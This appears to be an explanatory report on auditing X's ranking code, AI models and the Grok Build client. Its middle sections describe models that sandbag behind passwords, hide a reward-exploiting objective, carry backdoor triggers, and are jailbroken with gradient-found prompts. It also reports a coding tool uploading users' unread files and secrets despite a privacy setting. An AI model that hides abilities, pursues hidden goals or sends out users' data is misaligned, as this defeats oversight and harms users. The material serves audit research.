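X made its largest release on 13 August. The codebase grew to roughly 10 to 15 times its earlier size and included the weights, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said outsiders could run some of the systems themselves, "like the ranker and the score". X also said it would consider code changes from outsiders.

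People could now see how much X penalises a post that it predicts will not interest a reader. Peter Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* gives the weight on "not interested" as −43.2 in August. By his account, X has kept updating the code, and by early December the weight had reached −55.72, against 0.708 for a like, so one predicted "not interested" cancels nearly 79 predicted likes. Mick reads each release with the help of Anthropic's Claude, and nobody seems to have checked his figures independently.

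Even the latest change, from −53.07 to −55.72, could reorder a feed. Suppose a user is 7.7 percentage points more likely to like one post than another, and 0.1 points more likely to mark it "not interested" (both figures are invented). With everything else equal, the first post would have ranked above the second before the change and below it afterwards. An auditor who used the August weights in December would put some posts in the wrong order.

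The August release largely answered Thickstun's criticism of the weights, but not of the model. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026), an independent reading of the code by Clayton Bax, notes that X still supplied only the small version of Phoenix. X's documentation says the live service uses a larger version with more layers, but not how much larger it is. An experiment on the small model can show how the published code combines predictions into an order, but not whether the larger model would make the same predictions about the same user and so produce the same order.

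Before the release, X let some outside researchers test its ranker by training and running the Phoenix scoring system independently, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). The article gives X's own account and does not identify the researchers or their data. If the account is accurate, the published code was complete enough for outsiders to train a working ranker, which is a real improvement on January. But a model that outsiders train will behave like X's only if they train it in much the same way on similar data, so their success reveals little about how X's own model treats, say, political posts.

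Researchers can study the live feed without any code. Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with X users in the United States over seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The feed showed more conservative and activist posts and demoted traditional news outlets, according to Nature Asia (2026). The experiment is good evidence of what the feed did in 2023, but it doesn't identify which part of the system was responsible. Someone with a complete copy of the system could identify that part by removing the parts one at a time.

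### Should X publish its rule-violation classifiers?

X still withholds the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules. According to Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, the company wants to stop bad actors from using them to get round the rules or create spam. Bax found a smaller gap of the same kind in the code for detecting coordinated reply spam. The program loads its instructions for a language model from template files, which are missing. According to the source code, this is to make the system harder to game.

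This argument is reasonable because a spammer with a copy of the classifier could test thousands of wordings in private and send only one that passes. On the live site, each failed attempt gives X some evidence, and the spammer may lose an account. People also adapt to what X publishes. One thread of advice posted after the January release had more than 350,000 views, and Mick ends his thread with long lists of what the algorithm promotes and demotes.

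But X's judgement about what is too dangerous to publish has been inconsistent. It withheld the weights on actions for security reasons in January and published them in August. The August code also contains information that would be useful to spammers. Bax found that the spam check doesn't run on threads whose original author has fewer than 1,000 followers. It also skips replies from accounts with a high internal reputation score or a grey badge, which X gives to governments and multilateral organisations. X had not mentioned these exemptions in its announcement, and people outside the company could find them because the code was public.

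The code also shows what happens after the language model flags replies. The program discards the result if the newest reply is not among those flagged, or if the model flagged only one. It also drops the flag if the thread's original author has already replied to the suspected account. If a flag passes these checks, the program sets the reply's ranking score to zero and attaches a label that limits its visibility.

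An auditor could test the published rules without the missing templates by replacing the language model with a few lines of code that flag every reply. Any reply that still escaped would do so because of those rules. The test could not show how often X's model flags an innocent person, because the auditor would have replaced the model that makes those mistakes.

X could provide much of that information without revealing the templates. It could publish error rates on a sample of posts labelled by independent reviewers, or let selected researchers submit posts to the classifier and record the results. The argument about spammers justifies withholding the instructions, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the error rates.

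X has offered users a partial check, a page called "Under the Hood" that lists the labels on their accounts and posts. During the pilot, it is open only to randomly selected accounts that are at least a year old and have posted at least ten times in the past month. Volunteers could pool their records and look for labels that seem wrong, but those who suspect X of hiding their posts would not be a random sample of users.

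### The election filter in Brazil

The best example of outsiders using X's published code to catch a fault comes from Brazil. From 16 August 2026, when the election campaign began, the country's electoral court required platforms to stop recommending candidates' registered accounts to non-followers. X wrote and published a filter to do this, Brazil2026ElectionFilter. It covered 651 accounts at first, according to Tarde's *Rede social muda sistema e limita recomendações de candidatos no país* (2026).

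Tarde's *X descumpre filtro do TSE e recomenda perfis de candidatos* reports that the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo compared X's filter list with the accounts that candidates had declared to the court. On 25 August, X's list had 665 accounts and the court's had at least 2,107 X accounts, so at least 1,442 were missing from the filter. Folha also created two new accounts that followed no candidates and found declared candidates in the "For You" feed. That evening, after Folha had asked about the gap, X enlarged its list to almost 2,400 accounts. Folha then found no new recommendations of declared candidates.

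The filter could work correctly and still miss most of the candidates, because the list of accounts it used was faulty. If X had published the filter but not the list, a reader would probably have concluded that X was obeying the rule. Folha would still have seen candidates in its feed, but could not have counted how many the filter missed. Some of the candidates it saw had not declared their accounts or had misspelt them, and the two lists helped to separate those cases from X's own omissions.

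A coalition of parties counted 1,559 missing accounts and took the matter to the electoral court. On 27 August, Judge André Mendonça gave X 24 hours to explain. His questions included whether the published list matched the one in the live system, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *André Mendonça exige explicações do X sobre falhas no filtro de candidatos*. In its reply, X admitted that it had not updated the list between 14 and 25 August. It blamed the quality of the court's data and asked the court to suspend the rule, as TNOnline's *X aponta lacunas em regra do TSE e pede suspensão de filtro* reported.

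### The check that Musk promised

A month before the August release, Musk had promised a more general answer to the judge's question. On 15 July he said that X would open its entire codebase "with no exceptions" once it had finished a security review. He also invited third-party reviewers to confirm that the public code is what runs on X's servers (The News International, *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'*, 2026). Hutchinson pointed out at the time that earlier offers of this kind had fallen short (*Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, 2026).

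No report of such a check has surfaced. The researchers who ran Phoenix before the August release were testing the published code on their own, not inspecting X's servers. Bax writes that he could not verify that the released code matches what X runs, and that nobody outside the company can do so without the model from the live service.

Mick ran into the same problem with a single setting. X's code has a rule that gives posts labelled as fishing for replies no credit for the replies they are likely to attract. Everything around this rule is switched on in the public code, but X did not publish the last switch, which is inside the ranking itself. Mick thinks that switch is probably on.

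## What do weights and training data let auditors test?

Most outsiders who audit an AI model can only send it queries and read the replies. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists this black-box access as typical for academics and civil-society groups. A company's own staff normally have white-box access, which means they can also inspect and alter the model's weights and internal computation. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the same access to that model, though a hosted service under the same name may be running something different. A few developers also publish the training data.

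### How many queries are enough?

Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in a fraction *p* of its replies, and an auditor sends it queries like the ones that real users send. Each reply is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* replies in a row are all harmless is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous reply, this has to fall to 0.05, which gives

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

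If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 queries. For rare behaviours, *n* is close to 3 divided by *p*, so a behaviour that occurs in 1 in a million replies takes about 3 million queries. A service that answers 10 million requests a day would produce that behaviour about ten times a day.

The same calculation in reverse lets an auditor who gets 30,000 harmless replies and no harmful ones reject, at the usual 5% level, the hypothesis that the rate of harmful replies is 1 in 10,000 or higher. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) recommends treating audits as statistical tests like this one, because the hypothesis under test resembles a legal presumption. The developer has to produce the 30,000 harmless replies if the law presumes that the model is unsafe. Under a presumption of safety, the regulator has to find harmful replies, and a small test that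 finds none leaves the presumption in place.

All of this assumes that the test queries are as likely to set off the behaviour as the queries that matter. That assumption fails when the behaviour depends on a trigger the auditor doesn't know. Suppose someone has trained a model to write insecure code whenever the prompt contains a particular string of eight lowercase letters. The person who planted this backdoor can set it off every time, but an auditor would have to find the string among about 209 billion possibilities. Even an auditor who knew the format, which a real one wouldn't, would have to try 198 billion strings for a 95% chance of hitting the right one. Ordinary test prompts would almost never contain it, so a million harmless replies would be no evidence against the backdoor.

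### The argument over black-box audits

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that queries can show that a failure exists, but that no finite number of them can guarantee its absence without further assumptions. Black-box auditors also can't separate the model from the filters around it. If a hosted chatbot declines a request, they can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the reply, which matters if a customer can later switch the filter off. Google had taken the opposite position in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over a draft of its AI Act. It claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example.

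Cen and Alur defend black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should have. One reason they give is that a reply shows what the system did, whereas evidence from inside the model or from its training code needs interpretation before anyone can say what it means for users. Black-box tests also need few resources, and the same test works on very different models. Cen and Alur accept that such tests aren't enough in every context. Both papers consider queries necessary, and they disagree mainly about how much an auditor gains from other kinds of access. That gain depends on the auditing method.

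### Searching with gradients

An auditor who has the weights can calculate a gradient, which estimates how much a small change to each part of the input would raise or lower the chance of a given output. Developers use the same calculation in training to adjust the weights, while the auditor uses it to adjust the input and leaves the weights unchanged.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether adding any 20 words to a prompt could get a model to comply with a request it should refuse. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about a million ways to change one of the 20. A black-box auditor would need a query to test each change. With the weights, a single gradient calculation gives a rough estimate of the effect of every change, so the auditor can try the most promising few hundred, keep the best and repeat the process from there. The estimates are rough because a word, unlike the brightness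 of a pixel, can't change by a tiny amount.

This method finds failures that people would miss, because many of the resulting prompts look like gibberish that no human tester would think of typing. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights are secret, by using gradients on an open model to find prompts and then trying them on the closed models. Published weights can therefore help auditors test other companies' models too.

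Gradients are much less useful for finding the eight-letter password, because a gradient search relies on partial progress and a well-made password gives none. Seven correct letters produce the same harmless reply as zero. An auditor can instead alter the model's internal numbers directly and look for any state that produces the bad behaviour. Casper and colleagues think that a model that withstands this gives stronger assurance than one that withstands only bad prompts. But a model that fails may be failing in a state that no real text could put it in.

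### Fine-tuning to bring out hidden capabilities

A model may do badly on a test of dangerous skills because it lacks them, or because its training has taught it not to show them. Hiding a skill in this way is called sandbagging. An auditor with the weights can fine-tune the model on a few correct answers and test it again. If the score rises sharply, the model probably had the skill already, because so few examples are unlikely to have taught it.

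*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports an attempt at this in a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute with FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were honest but had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A second team had to work out which models were honest. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours and could question the models and read their internal activity, but not train them. It caught one of the two sandbaggers but wrongly accused all three honest models, so it classified one model of the five correctly.

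The second phase gave the auditors another 80 hours and allowed training. They caught the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, which is worse than guessing. They made these errors because fine-tuning sometimes improved the honest models too, so a better score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

Fine-tuning measured capability much better. Training on a single correct demonstration from the test in question restored every sandbagging model to full performance. That may be all a safety auditor needs, because the danger depends on what the model can do, whether or not it was hiding the ability. However, training on other tests, or training the model not to refuse, didn't work. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models with passwords may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for reasons of their own.

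Auditors can also fine-tune an open model to see what other people could do with it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that users can undo standard safety training within dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Developers of more resistant methods often claim that their methods withstand thousands of steps, but the best withstood only several hundred when other teams attacked them.

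Despite this, the 2026 paper identified only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such an attack before release. Outsiders can test the others only after the weights are public, when nobody can recall them. They also can't try every attack, because an attacker can vary the examples, the speed and length of training, and the algorithm, or skip fine-tuning and prune parts of the network instead. Defences that stop one attack often fail against another, so a pass shows only that the model withstood the attacks the auditor tried.

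### Reading activations

An auditor with the weights can record a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. The simplest tool for reading them is a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to distinguish, for example, the activations behind a lie from those behind an honest answer. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into many features, some of which people can label, such as "criticism of government". The logit lens converts activations from partway through the model into the words it would output if it stopped there.

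Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor testing whether a model panders to users' politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only look for signs of pandering in conversations. With activations, the auditor can check whether a classifier can tell from them if the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If it can't, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't pander to them. The classifier's failure would be much stronger evidence against pandering than many neutral replies, as long as the classifier was good enough to detect a difference if there was one.

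In the sandbagging contest, probes correctly raised suspicion of one of the sandbaggers across many tests, but they also raised false alarms. Overusing double negatives, one of the honest habits the first team had given its models, was enough to disrupt the probes. The auditors had trouble deciding how far to trust the probes, even when the results were right.

### A hidden objective and four teams

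The best-known test of deeper access is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, which automatically rate a model's replies during training. They invented quirks in how reward models score replies, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the model on fabricated documents describing them. The model learned to exploit the quirks, including some it had encountered only in the documents. They then trained it not to admit what it was doing.

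Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had the weights and the training data, and the fourth could only send queries. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first three teams found the objective and the fourth did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data.

This is suggestive, but only one team lacked access, and it may have been unlucky or less skilled. The successful teams had both weights and training data, so we can't tell which made the difference, though searching documents for the word "chocolate" is much easier than interpreting activations.

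Human teams can't repeat such a game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours, including a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and had an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, try to identify them. The agent had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools and could name ten suspected behaviours per attempt. With an ordinary chat interface, it succeeded 35.5% of the time.

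The best tools used only the model's inputs and outputs. In one, a helper model wrote many opening fragments and the target continued them as plain text, outside the usual conversation format, which raised success to 58.0%. Another had the target write the user's next message, where it had not been trained to hide its faults, and reached 53.2%. Tools that read or altered activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but slightly lowered the agent's success on models trained hardest to hide their faults. One tool, which alters activations to make a model more honest, lowered success overall. It often led models to report faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

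Sheshadri and colleagues class the best-performing tools as black-box because they use only the model's inputs and outputs. But many commercial services accept only properly formatted conversations and don't let customers write half of the model's reply or ask it to play the user. Anyone running the weights on their own machine can enter any text. Auditors may therefore get much of the benefit of having weights without examining the model's activations.

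### Why the evidence from inside is so mixed

A tool that reads activations can look useful only because it prompts the investigator to ask better questions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed 720 small models to rule this out. Each model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a car, by applying a hidden rule to some of ten listed attributes. Some models explain their decisions truthfully, some give no explanation, and some confidently explain a false rule. An AI investigator sees ten decisions, with or without the output of one internal tool, and has to predict the rest.

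Asking the model worked as well as any internal tool, or better, when the explanations were truthful. When they were missing or false, gradient-based tools, which show the attributes that most affected each answer, improved the predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and a technique for tracing circuits gave no reliable benefit. They mostly detected attributes in the model's input, whether or not those attributes affected its answers.

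Zhong and colleagues also proved that any such tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(*I*/2), where *I* is the information the tool gives about the model's next answer beyond what the investigator already has from the transcript, the model's explanation and the new question. If the tool adds 0.02 nats of information (nats are the natural-logarithm version of bits), the best achievable accuracy can rise by at most 10 percentage points. If the tool only repeats what the model would have said when asked, *I* is zero and the best achievable accuracy doesn't improve.

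Later work suggests that the logit lens may have performed poorly partly because training had damaged the models it was tested on. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 of these models and found that their chat quality had dropped to 85.7% of the original model's and that their written reasoning had become easy to tell apart from the original's. Wang and colleagues then retrained the models more gently with the same hidden rules. The logit lens improved most on the models that recovered most of their general ability.

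Tests on artificial models can also make internal tools look more effective than they are. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in 61 models using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but the method still greatly affected how easily internal tools could find the quirk. It was often hardest to find when the researchers mixed it into the developer's normal training, which is probably closest to how a real fault would arise.

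An auditor who reads activations and finds nothing therefore can't rely on a tool's laboratory success rate. A positive result is easier to use because the auditor can follow it up with queries. In one set of *AuditBench* trials, a sparse autoencoder showed features related to AI regulation, and the agent began asking about AI laws. It found the model's hidden bias in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 without the tool. With plain-text continuation, the agent found the bias in 15 attempts.

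### What training data add

In the experiment on quirks, Szablewski and colleagues changed some of the training examples for OLMo 2, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and reran one stage of its training. They could do this because Ai2 publishes the whole training process and the data as well as the weights. An auditor with only the weights can study the existing model, but also needs the data and code to test how it would have turned out if the developer had trained it differently.

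Few developers publish this much. Ai2 released OLMo 3 in November 2025 with its weights, training data, code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Apertus, released by a group of Swiss public institutions in September 2025, has open weights, checkpoints, training code and the scripts needed to rebuild its dataset. The older and much smaller Pythia models also come with many checkpoints. These fully open models are far from the largest. The largest OLMo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, whose training data Moonshot AI has not released, has nearly 90 times as many.

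Training data let an auditor look for the origin of a particular output. Ai2's tool OLMoTrace searches the training text for long passages that appear word for word in a model's reply. If the model repeats a false claim about a medicine, the auditor may find the web page where the claim appeared. A match doesn't prove that the page caused the reply, because the model could have learned the claim from paraphrases that the search doesn't catch. Retraining the model without the suspected sources would give stronger evidence, which is feasible for a small model but very expensive for a large one.

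An auditor can also check for contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data. A contaminated model may score well on a safety test because it has memorized the answers. Auditors usually search the data for long runs of words from the test, set aside the questions they find, and score the model on the rest. This search can miss reworded or translated copies. Without the data, outsiders can only guess at contamination from suspicious patterns in the scores.

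Auditors can find problems in the training data themselves. LAION-5B is a public list of more than 5 billion links to images with captions, and developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding 3,226 entries suspected of linking to child sexual abuse material, of which outside organisations had confirmed 1,008. To avoid viewing the images, he relied largely on matching their digital fingerprints against those of known illegal material. The true number was probably higher, because many links had stopped working and the fingerprint collections are incomplete. LAION, the German non-profit behind the list, took it offline.

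Thiel could count those images because LAION had published its list. Nobody could have counted them by inspecting the weights of a model trained on them. Developers who keep their data secret may have the same problem or a worse one, and outsiders have no comparable way to find out. Casper and colleagues cite Thiel's work as one of several audits that found overlooked hateful, sexual or abusive material in widely used datasets. They add that data access helps auditors look for poisoned documents.

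An auditor who has confirmed that a developer filtered its training data still needs to test the model, because filtering does not guarantee safety. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues describe mixed results from removing dangerous material before training. Several teams greatly reduced what their models knew about biological threats, but one attempt at filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective. Models can also piece together facts that no single document states, and no theory reliably predicts a large model's abilities from its data.

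### Backdoors that inspection can't find

There is a theoretical limit to what full access can achieve. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical client who pays an outside firm to train a model. The firm wants to be able to change the model's answer to any input by altering the input slightly, without the client noticing.

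The first construction works for any kind of model. The firm adds a hidden check that changes the answer when the input contains a valid digital signature. An auditor who can only send queries can't find even one input on which the altered model behaves differently from the original, because that would require forging a signature. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption most internet commerce already relies on. An auditor who inspects the model might still notice the added check.

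The second construction is hidden even from an auditor who has the complete model and the training data. It applies to a much simpler class of model, based on random Fourier features. To build such a model, the firm draws random numbers once, uses them to transform each input, and trains only a simple final layer on the result. A dishonest firm draws the random numbers from a secretly skewed distribution and follows every other step correctly. To tell the skewed numbers from ordinary random ones efficiently, anyone without the secret key would have to solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which is at least as hard as certain lattice problems that cryptographers believe no fast algorithm can solve. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random weights, under a different assumption.

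Neither white-box result covers large language models, whose many layers are all trained, so the results don't show that a backdoor in a model like Kimi K3 would be impossible to find. They do rule out a general guarantee that an auditor with enough access will find every backdoor. In the Fourier case, the firm cheats only in its choice of random numbers, so a client could prevent it by supplying those numbers and checking that the firm used them. The client would need a say in the training to do this, which downloading the finished weights doesn't give.

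### What an audit costs

Testing with queries is cheap unless the behaviour is very rare. Suppose a query and its reply cost one cent. The 30,000 queries needed to test for a rate of 1 in 10,000 would cost $300, and the 3 million needed for 1 in a million would cost $30,000. Someone also has to judge the replies. A single fine-tuning attack can also be cheap. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues say that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though the total rises quickly if the auditor tries many variations.

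Size is a bigger obstacle. An auditor would need at least 20 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights of Kimi K3, and more to run the model or calculate gradients. The licence lets university groups do all of this, but few could afford to.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, published on 25 November 2026, Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how far one resource can make up for another. Cen had defended black-box access in 2024. On three tasks, they varied the depth of access, the number of queries or transcripts the auditor has ("data"), and the size of the probe the auditor trains ("compute"), which never exceeded 200,000 parameters per layer of access. The study doesn't estimate what audits cost.

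The first task was to estimate how differently a simple classifier treats two groups of people. More queries and a larger probe helped a lot, and access to the classifier's internals added little. This makes sense because the gap between the groups is the difference between their average outputs, and any auditor can see the outputs.

The second task was to catch a developer who answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the final yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5 however many queries they had, because each prediction was plausible in itself. Scores rose as the auditor saw more of the internal layers.

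For the third task, detecting lies by four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the benefit of internal access came from the layer closest to the output. A probe with that layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 for one with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access. With both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts, the probe scored 0.98. A company reluctant to reveal everything could give auditors only that layer with little loss in lie detection, at least on this task. On Mistral's model, however, deeper layers kept helping, and extra transcripts could make up for missing layers.

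The probes were trained on lies that the models had been instructed to tell. When Goyal and colleagues tested them on other kinds of lie, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model avoids a harmful request by choosing an answer it would not normally give, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. Training on more transcripts of the original kind often made the results on new kinds slightly worse.

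## What can be learned from a program shipped without its source?

Users of a commercial AI service usually get neither its source code nor its weights, but many install a client. An auditor can take that client apart and watch what it does. A researcher found this way that Grok Build was uploading whole projects, and published the finding three days before SpaceXAI released the source code.

### Five methods, from easy to hard

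The quickest method is to list the readable text in the binary, which a standard tool called strings does in seconds. Error messages, file names and web addresses mostly survive compilation as ordinary text because the program needs them when it runs. If the list includes the address of a storage server, that doesn't prove that the program sends anything there, because the address may belong to old code that never runs.

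Recording network traffic takes more preparation, because most programs encrypt what they send. The auditor installs a proxy, a program that passes messages between the client and the internet, and sets the computer to trust the proxy's security certificate. The client then encrypts its messages for the proxy, which decrypts them, saves a copy and encrypts them again for the real server. Some clients accept only their maker's certificate, so the auditor has to alter them first. A recording is strong evidence that one version of a program sent certain data to a certain address. A recording that contains nothing suspicious is evidence only about the sessions recorded.

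Many clients are written in JavaScript, which companies usually minify before release by removing comments and line breaks and shortening names. The line `if (settings.uploadAllowed) sendProject(folder)` might become `if(a.uploadAllowed)b(c)`. A formatting tool can restore the layout but not the original names. The logic is still complete, so a patient reader can work out that `b` sends a project somewhere.

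Compiled programs are harder to read. A disassembler lists the machine's instructions, and a decompiler such as Ghidra, which the US National Security Agency distributes free, reconstructs functions, loops and variables from them, partly by guesswork. A large program can take an expert weeks. An auditor who succeeds can establish exactly when the program does something, including under conditions that no tester would happen to create. The law on decompilation differs between countries.

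Some companies also put a model on the user's device. To extract it, an auditor has to find the weights file, work out its format, convert it to run in ordinary software and check that the copy gives the same outputs as the original. The auditor can then use all the methods that work on open weights, including gradient searches, but only on that version of the model.

### What Grok Build sent

In *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* (July 2026), the pseudonymous researcher cereblab reported using the first two methods on version 0.2.93 of Grok Build. The readable text in the binary included the name of a Google storage area, "grok-code-session-traces", and the file names of a component called xai-data-collector. These names suggested where to look, and cereblab then recorded the program's traffic to find out what it sent.

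The test projects contained marker files, each with a made-up phrase that existed nowhere else. If the phrase turned up in the traffic, it must have come from that file. One was a secrets file, where programmers keep passwords, with a fake access key and a fake database password. When Grok Build read this file, it sent both values to the company unaltered, in the request to the model and again in an archive bound for storage.

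Coding assistants have to send the model the files it works on, so a more telling test was whether Grok Build also sent files it had no reason to open. cereblab planted another marked file and told the program to reply "OK" without reading anything. The marker didn't appear in the requests to the model. An auditor who had recorded only those requests would have concluded that unread files stayed on the user's machine.

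But Grok Build had a second channel, which sent data to storage. cereblab ran it on a project with 12 gigabytes of random data, which can't be compressed, so the size of the upload shows roughly how much of the project left the machine. The storage channel sent 5.10 GiB before cereblab stopped recording. In the same session, the model channel sent 192 KB, about 27,800 times less and too little to hold the files, so the model can't have read them. Uploads to storage continued even after the server began refusing model requests because the free allowance had run out.

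These figures measure only how much data Grok Build sent. To find out what the data contained, cereblab went back to a real project, planted a new marker in a file and again told the program not to open any files. Grok Build uploaded a Git bundle of about 152 KB, a single file that holds a project together with the history of its changes. cereblab unpacked the intercepted bundle with Git's ordinary copying command and recovered the history and 47 files, including the unread file with its marker intact. The same test on a second, unrelated project gave the same result.

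The history matters because people sometimes save a password in a project by mistake and delete it later. The security news site The Hacker News explained that the deleted password is still in the history, so it would have gone to the company too. The site also reported that in cereblab's tests of rival tools, Claude Code and Codex sent no such bundle. Google's Gemini client sent none while idle, but it hit a usage limit before finishing a realistic task.

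### The opt-out that didn't work, and one that did

In the run that produced the bundle, cereblab had switched off "Improve the model", the obvious privacy setting, but Grok Build uploaded the project anyway. The settings the server sent to the client still had uploads switched on. The option apparently controlled whether the company could train on the data and had no effect on whether it was uploaded.

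SpaceXAI said that all users had "always had the ability to disable data upload", in a statement reproduced in Slashdot's *'Grok Build' Coding Tool Open Sourced This Week*. In the comments under cereblab's study, a user called wetlink reported that a line in the program's configuration file blocked the upload of whole projects, even when wetlink tried to force an upload. The company's statement may therefore be true for people who knew about that line, but it is misleading about everyone else, who would have tried the privacy setting and reasonably expected it to work.

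wetlink had the same binary as cereblab, with an identical digital fingerprint, on a second machine. Its logs recorded 339 project snapshots joining the queue for upload, from four projects. In one session, the "project" was the user's entire home directory. A queued upload is weaker evidence than an intercepted one, because the program might drop it before sending it.

Both researchers publicly corrected their mistakes. cereblab first concluded that the large uploads had failed and never left the machine, because a tool measuring a single process's traffic showed less than a megabyte. The uploads were running in a separate process, and some went straight to Google's addresses. wetlink first reported that two other settings in the configuration file did nothing, but values left over in the test machine's environment had been overriding them. The settings worked in a clean environment.

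### What cereblab did not prove

The study lists its own limits. It doesn't show that the company trained models on the uploaded code, or that an upload of the full 12 gigabytes would have finished. cereblab also tested smaller projects but kept the log only for the largest. The claim that the setup instructions didn't mention the uploads is based on the installation script and the quick-start guide, not on a search of all the company's documents. cereblab also didn't test whether the program uploaded files that Git had been told to ignore, or try every type of account.

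The fake secrets also didn't look much like real access keys, which are long random strings with recognisable beginnings. A filter that removes real keys could therefore have missed the fake ones. cereblab acknowledges this, and claims only that this particular secrets file was sent unaltered.

A recording of traffic also cannot show what happens to the data after they reach the server. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* listed several open questions, including how long the company had stored the data and whether anyone had looked at them.

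### The switch on the server

The uploads stopped on 13 July, and cereblab recorded none in six more tests of the same binary. The server's reply to the client's request for settings had changed, and it now turned project uploads off. According to The Hacker News, the developer Peter Dedene reported the same reply on his account, so the change wasn't limited to cereblab.

Someone who first tested version 0.2.93 on 14 July would have found no uploads and might have thought that cereblab had made up its report of them, but both results would have been correct. A finding about a program with server-side settings therefore needs a date and a record of the settings, as well as a version number.

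A separate analysis of version 0.2.99 found that the upload code was still in the program, disabled only by a server setting. The company could therefore have restarted the uploads without installing anything on users' machines. Gergely reports in *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* that Wes Eklund, an engineer at Amazon's cloud division, also found the code in later updates.

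Even with the source code, outsiders can't fully predict the behaviour of a program that takes settings from a server. Suppose the source contains the rule "upload the project if the server allows it". Nobody outside the company can see whether the server will allow uploads tomorrow, or whether it gives all users the same answer. The company could even switch a function off for the accounts of known auditors. A cautious auditor therefore assumes that every server-side setting takes its most harmful value, then checks whether anything on the user's machine can override it.

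Without the source code, wetlink worked out that the Grok Build client checked the user's environment variables first, then the configuration file, then the server's setting. At least in that version, the company decided whether to upload only if the user had set nothing locally, such as a block on uploads in the configuration file.

### The source code that followed

When SpaceXAI published the client on 15 July, it still contained part of the upload code. Willison searched the code with Claude Code and found a file for sending data to Google's storage. The function for uploading a session's archive now only returned an error indicating that the upload was unavailable.

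A function hard-coded to return an error is a stronger safeguard than a server-side setting, because no reply from the server can make it upload anything. To re-enable it, the company would have to change the code and release a new version, but the program installs updates automatically unless the user turns this off. Willison wrote only that the old code seemed to be disabled. The function he described handled the session archive, one of the two kinds of upload that cereblab had found. Checking whether any route remained for uploading a whole project would require following every call to the storage code.

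Some uploading continued in later versions. The software company Appwrite noted in its review of the release that the configuration guide published with the source has a switch for uploading traces, the records of a session. Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Build 1.0.20* (2026), an outside log of changes to the program, records that the version of 4 September could wait for trace uploads to finish before it returned an answer. When running a single task without a user present, that version allowed about 150 seconds at the end for uploads still in the queue. The log doesn't describe what is in the traces or mention whole projects. But anyone who concluded from the July source that the client no longer uploaded anything would have been wrong by September, if not earlier.

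The published source doesn't show when or why the company added the uploads, because the code was released as a single block of 844,530 lines without its earlier history. The internal version number of 0.2.93, the program cereblab had tested, isn't in it, so outsiders can't compare the code before and after the scandal. *Grok Build Is Now Open Source — What Exactly Was Opened?*, an independent developer's analysis, found that the internal version number displayed by a newer official Mac program, version 0.2.102, was also missing from the public code, though this isn't evidence of tampering.

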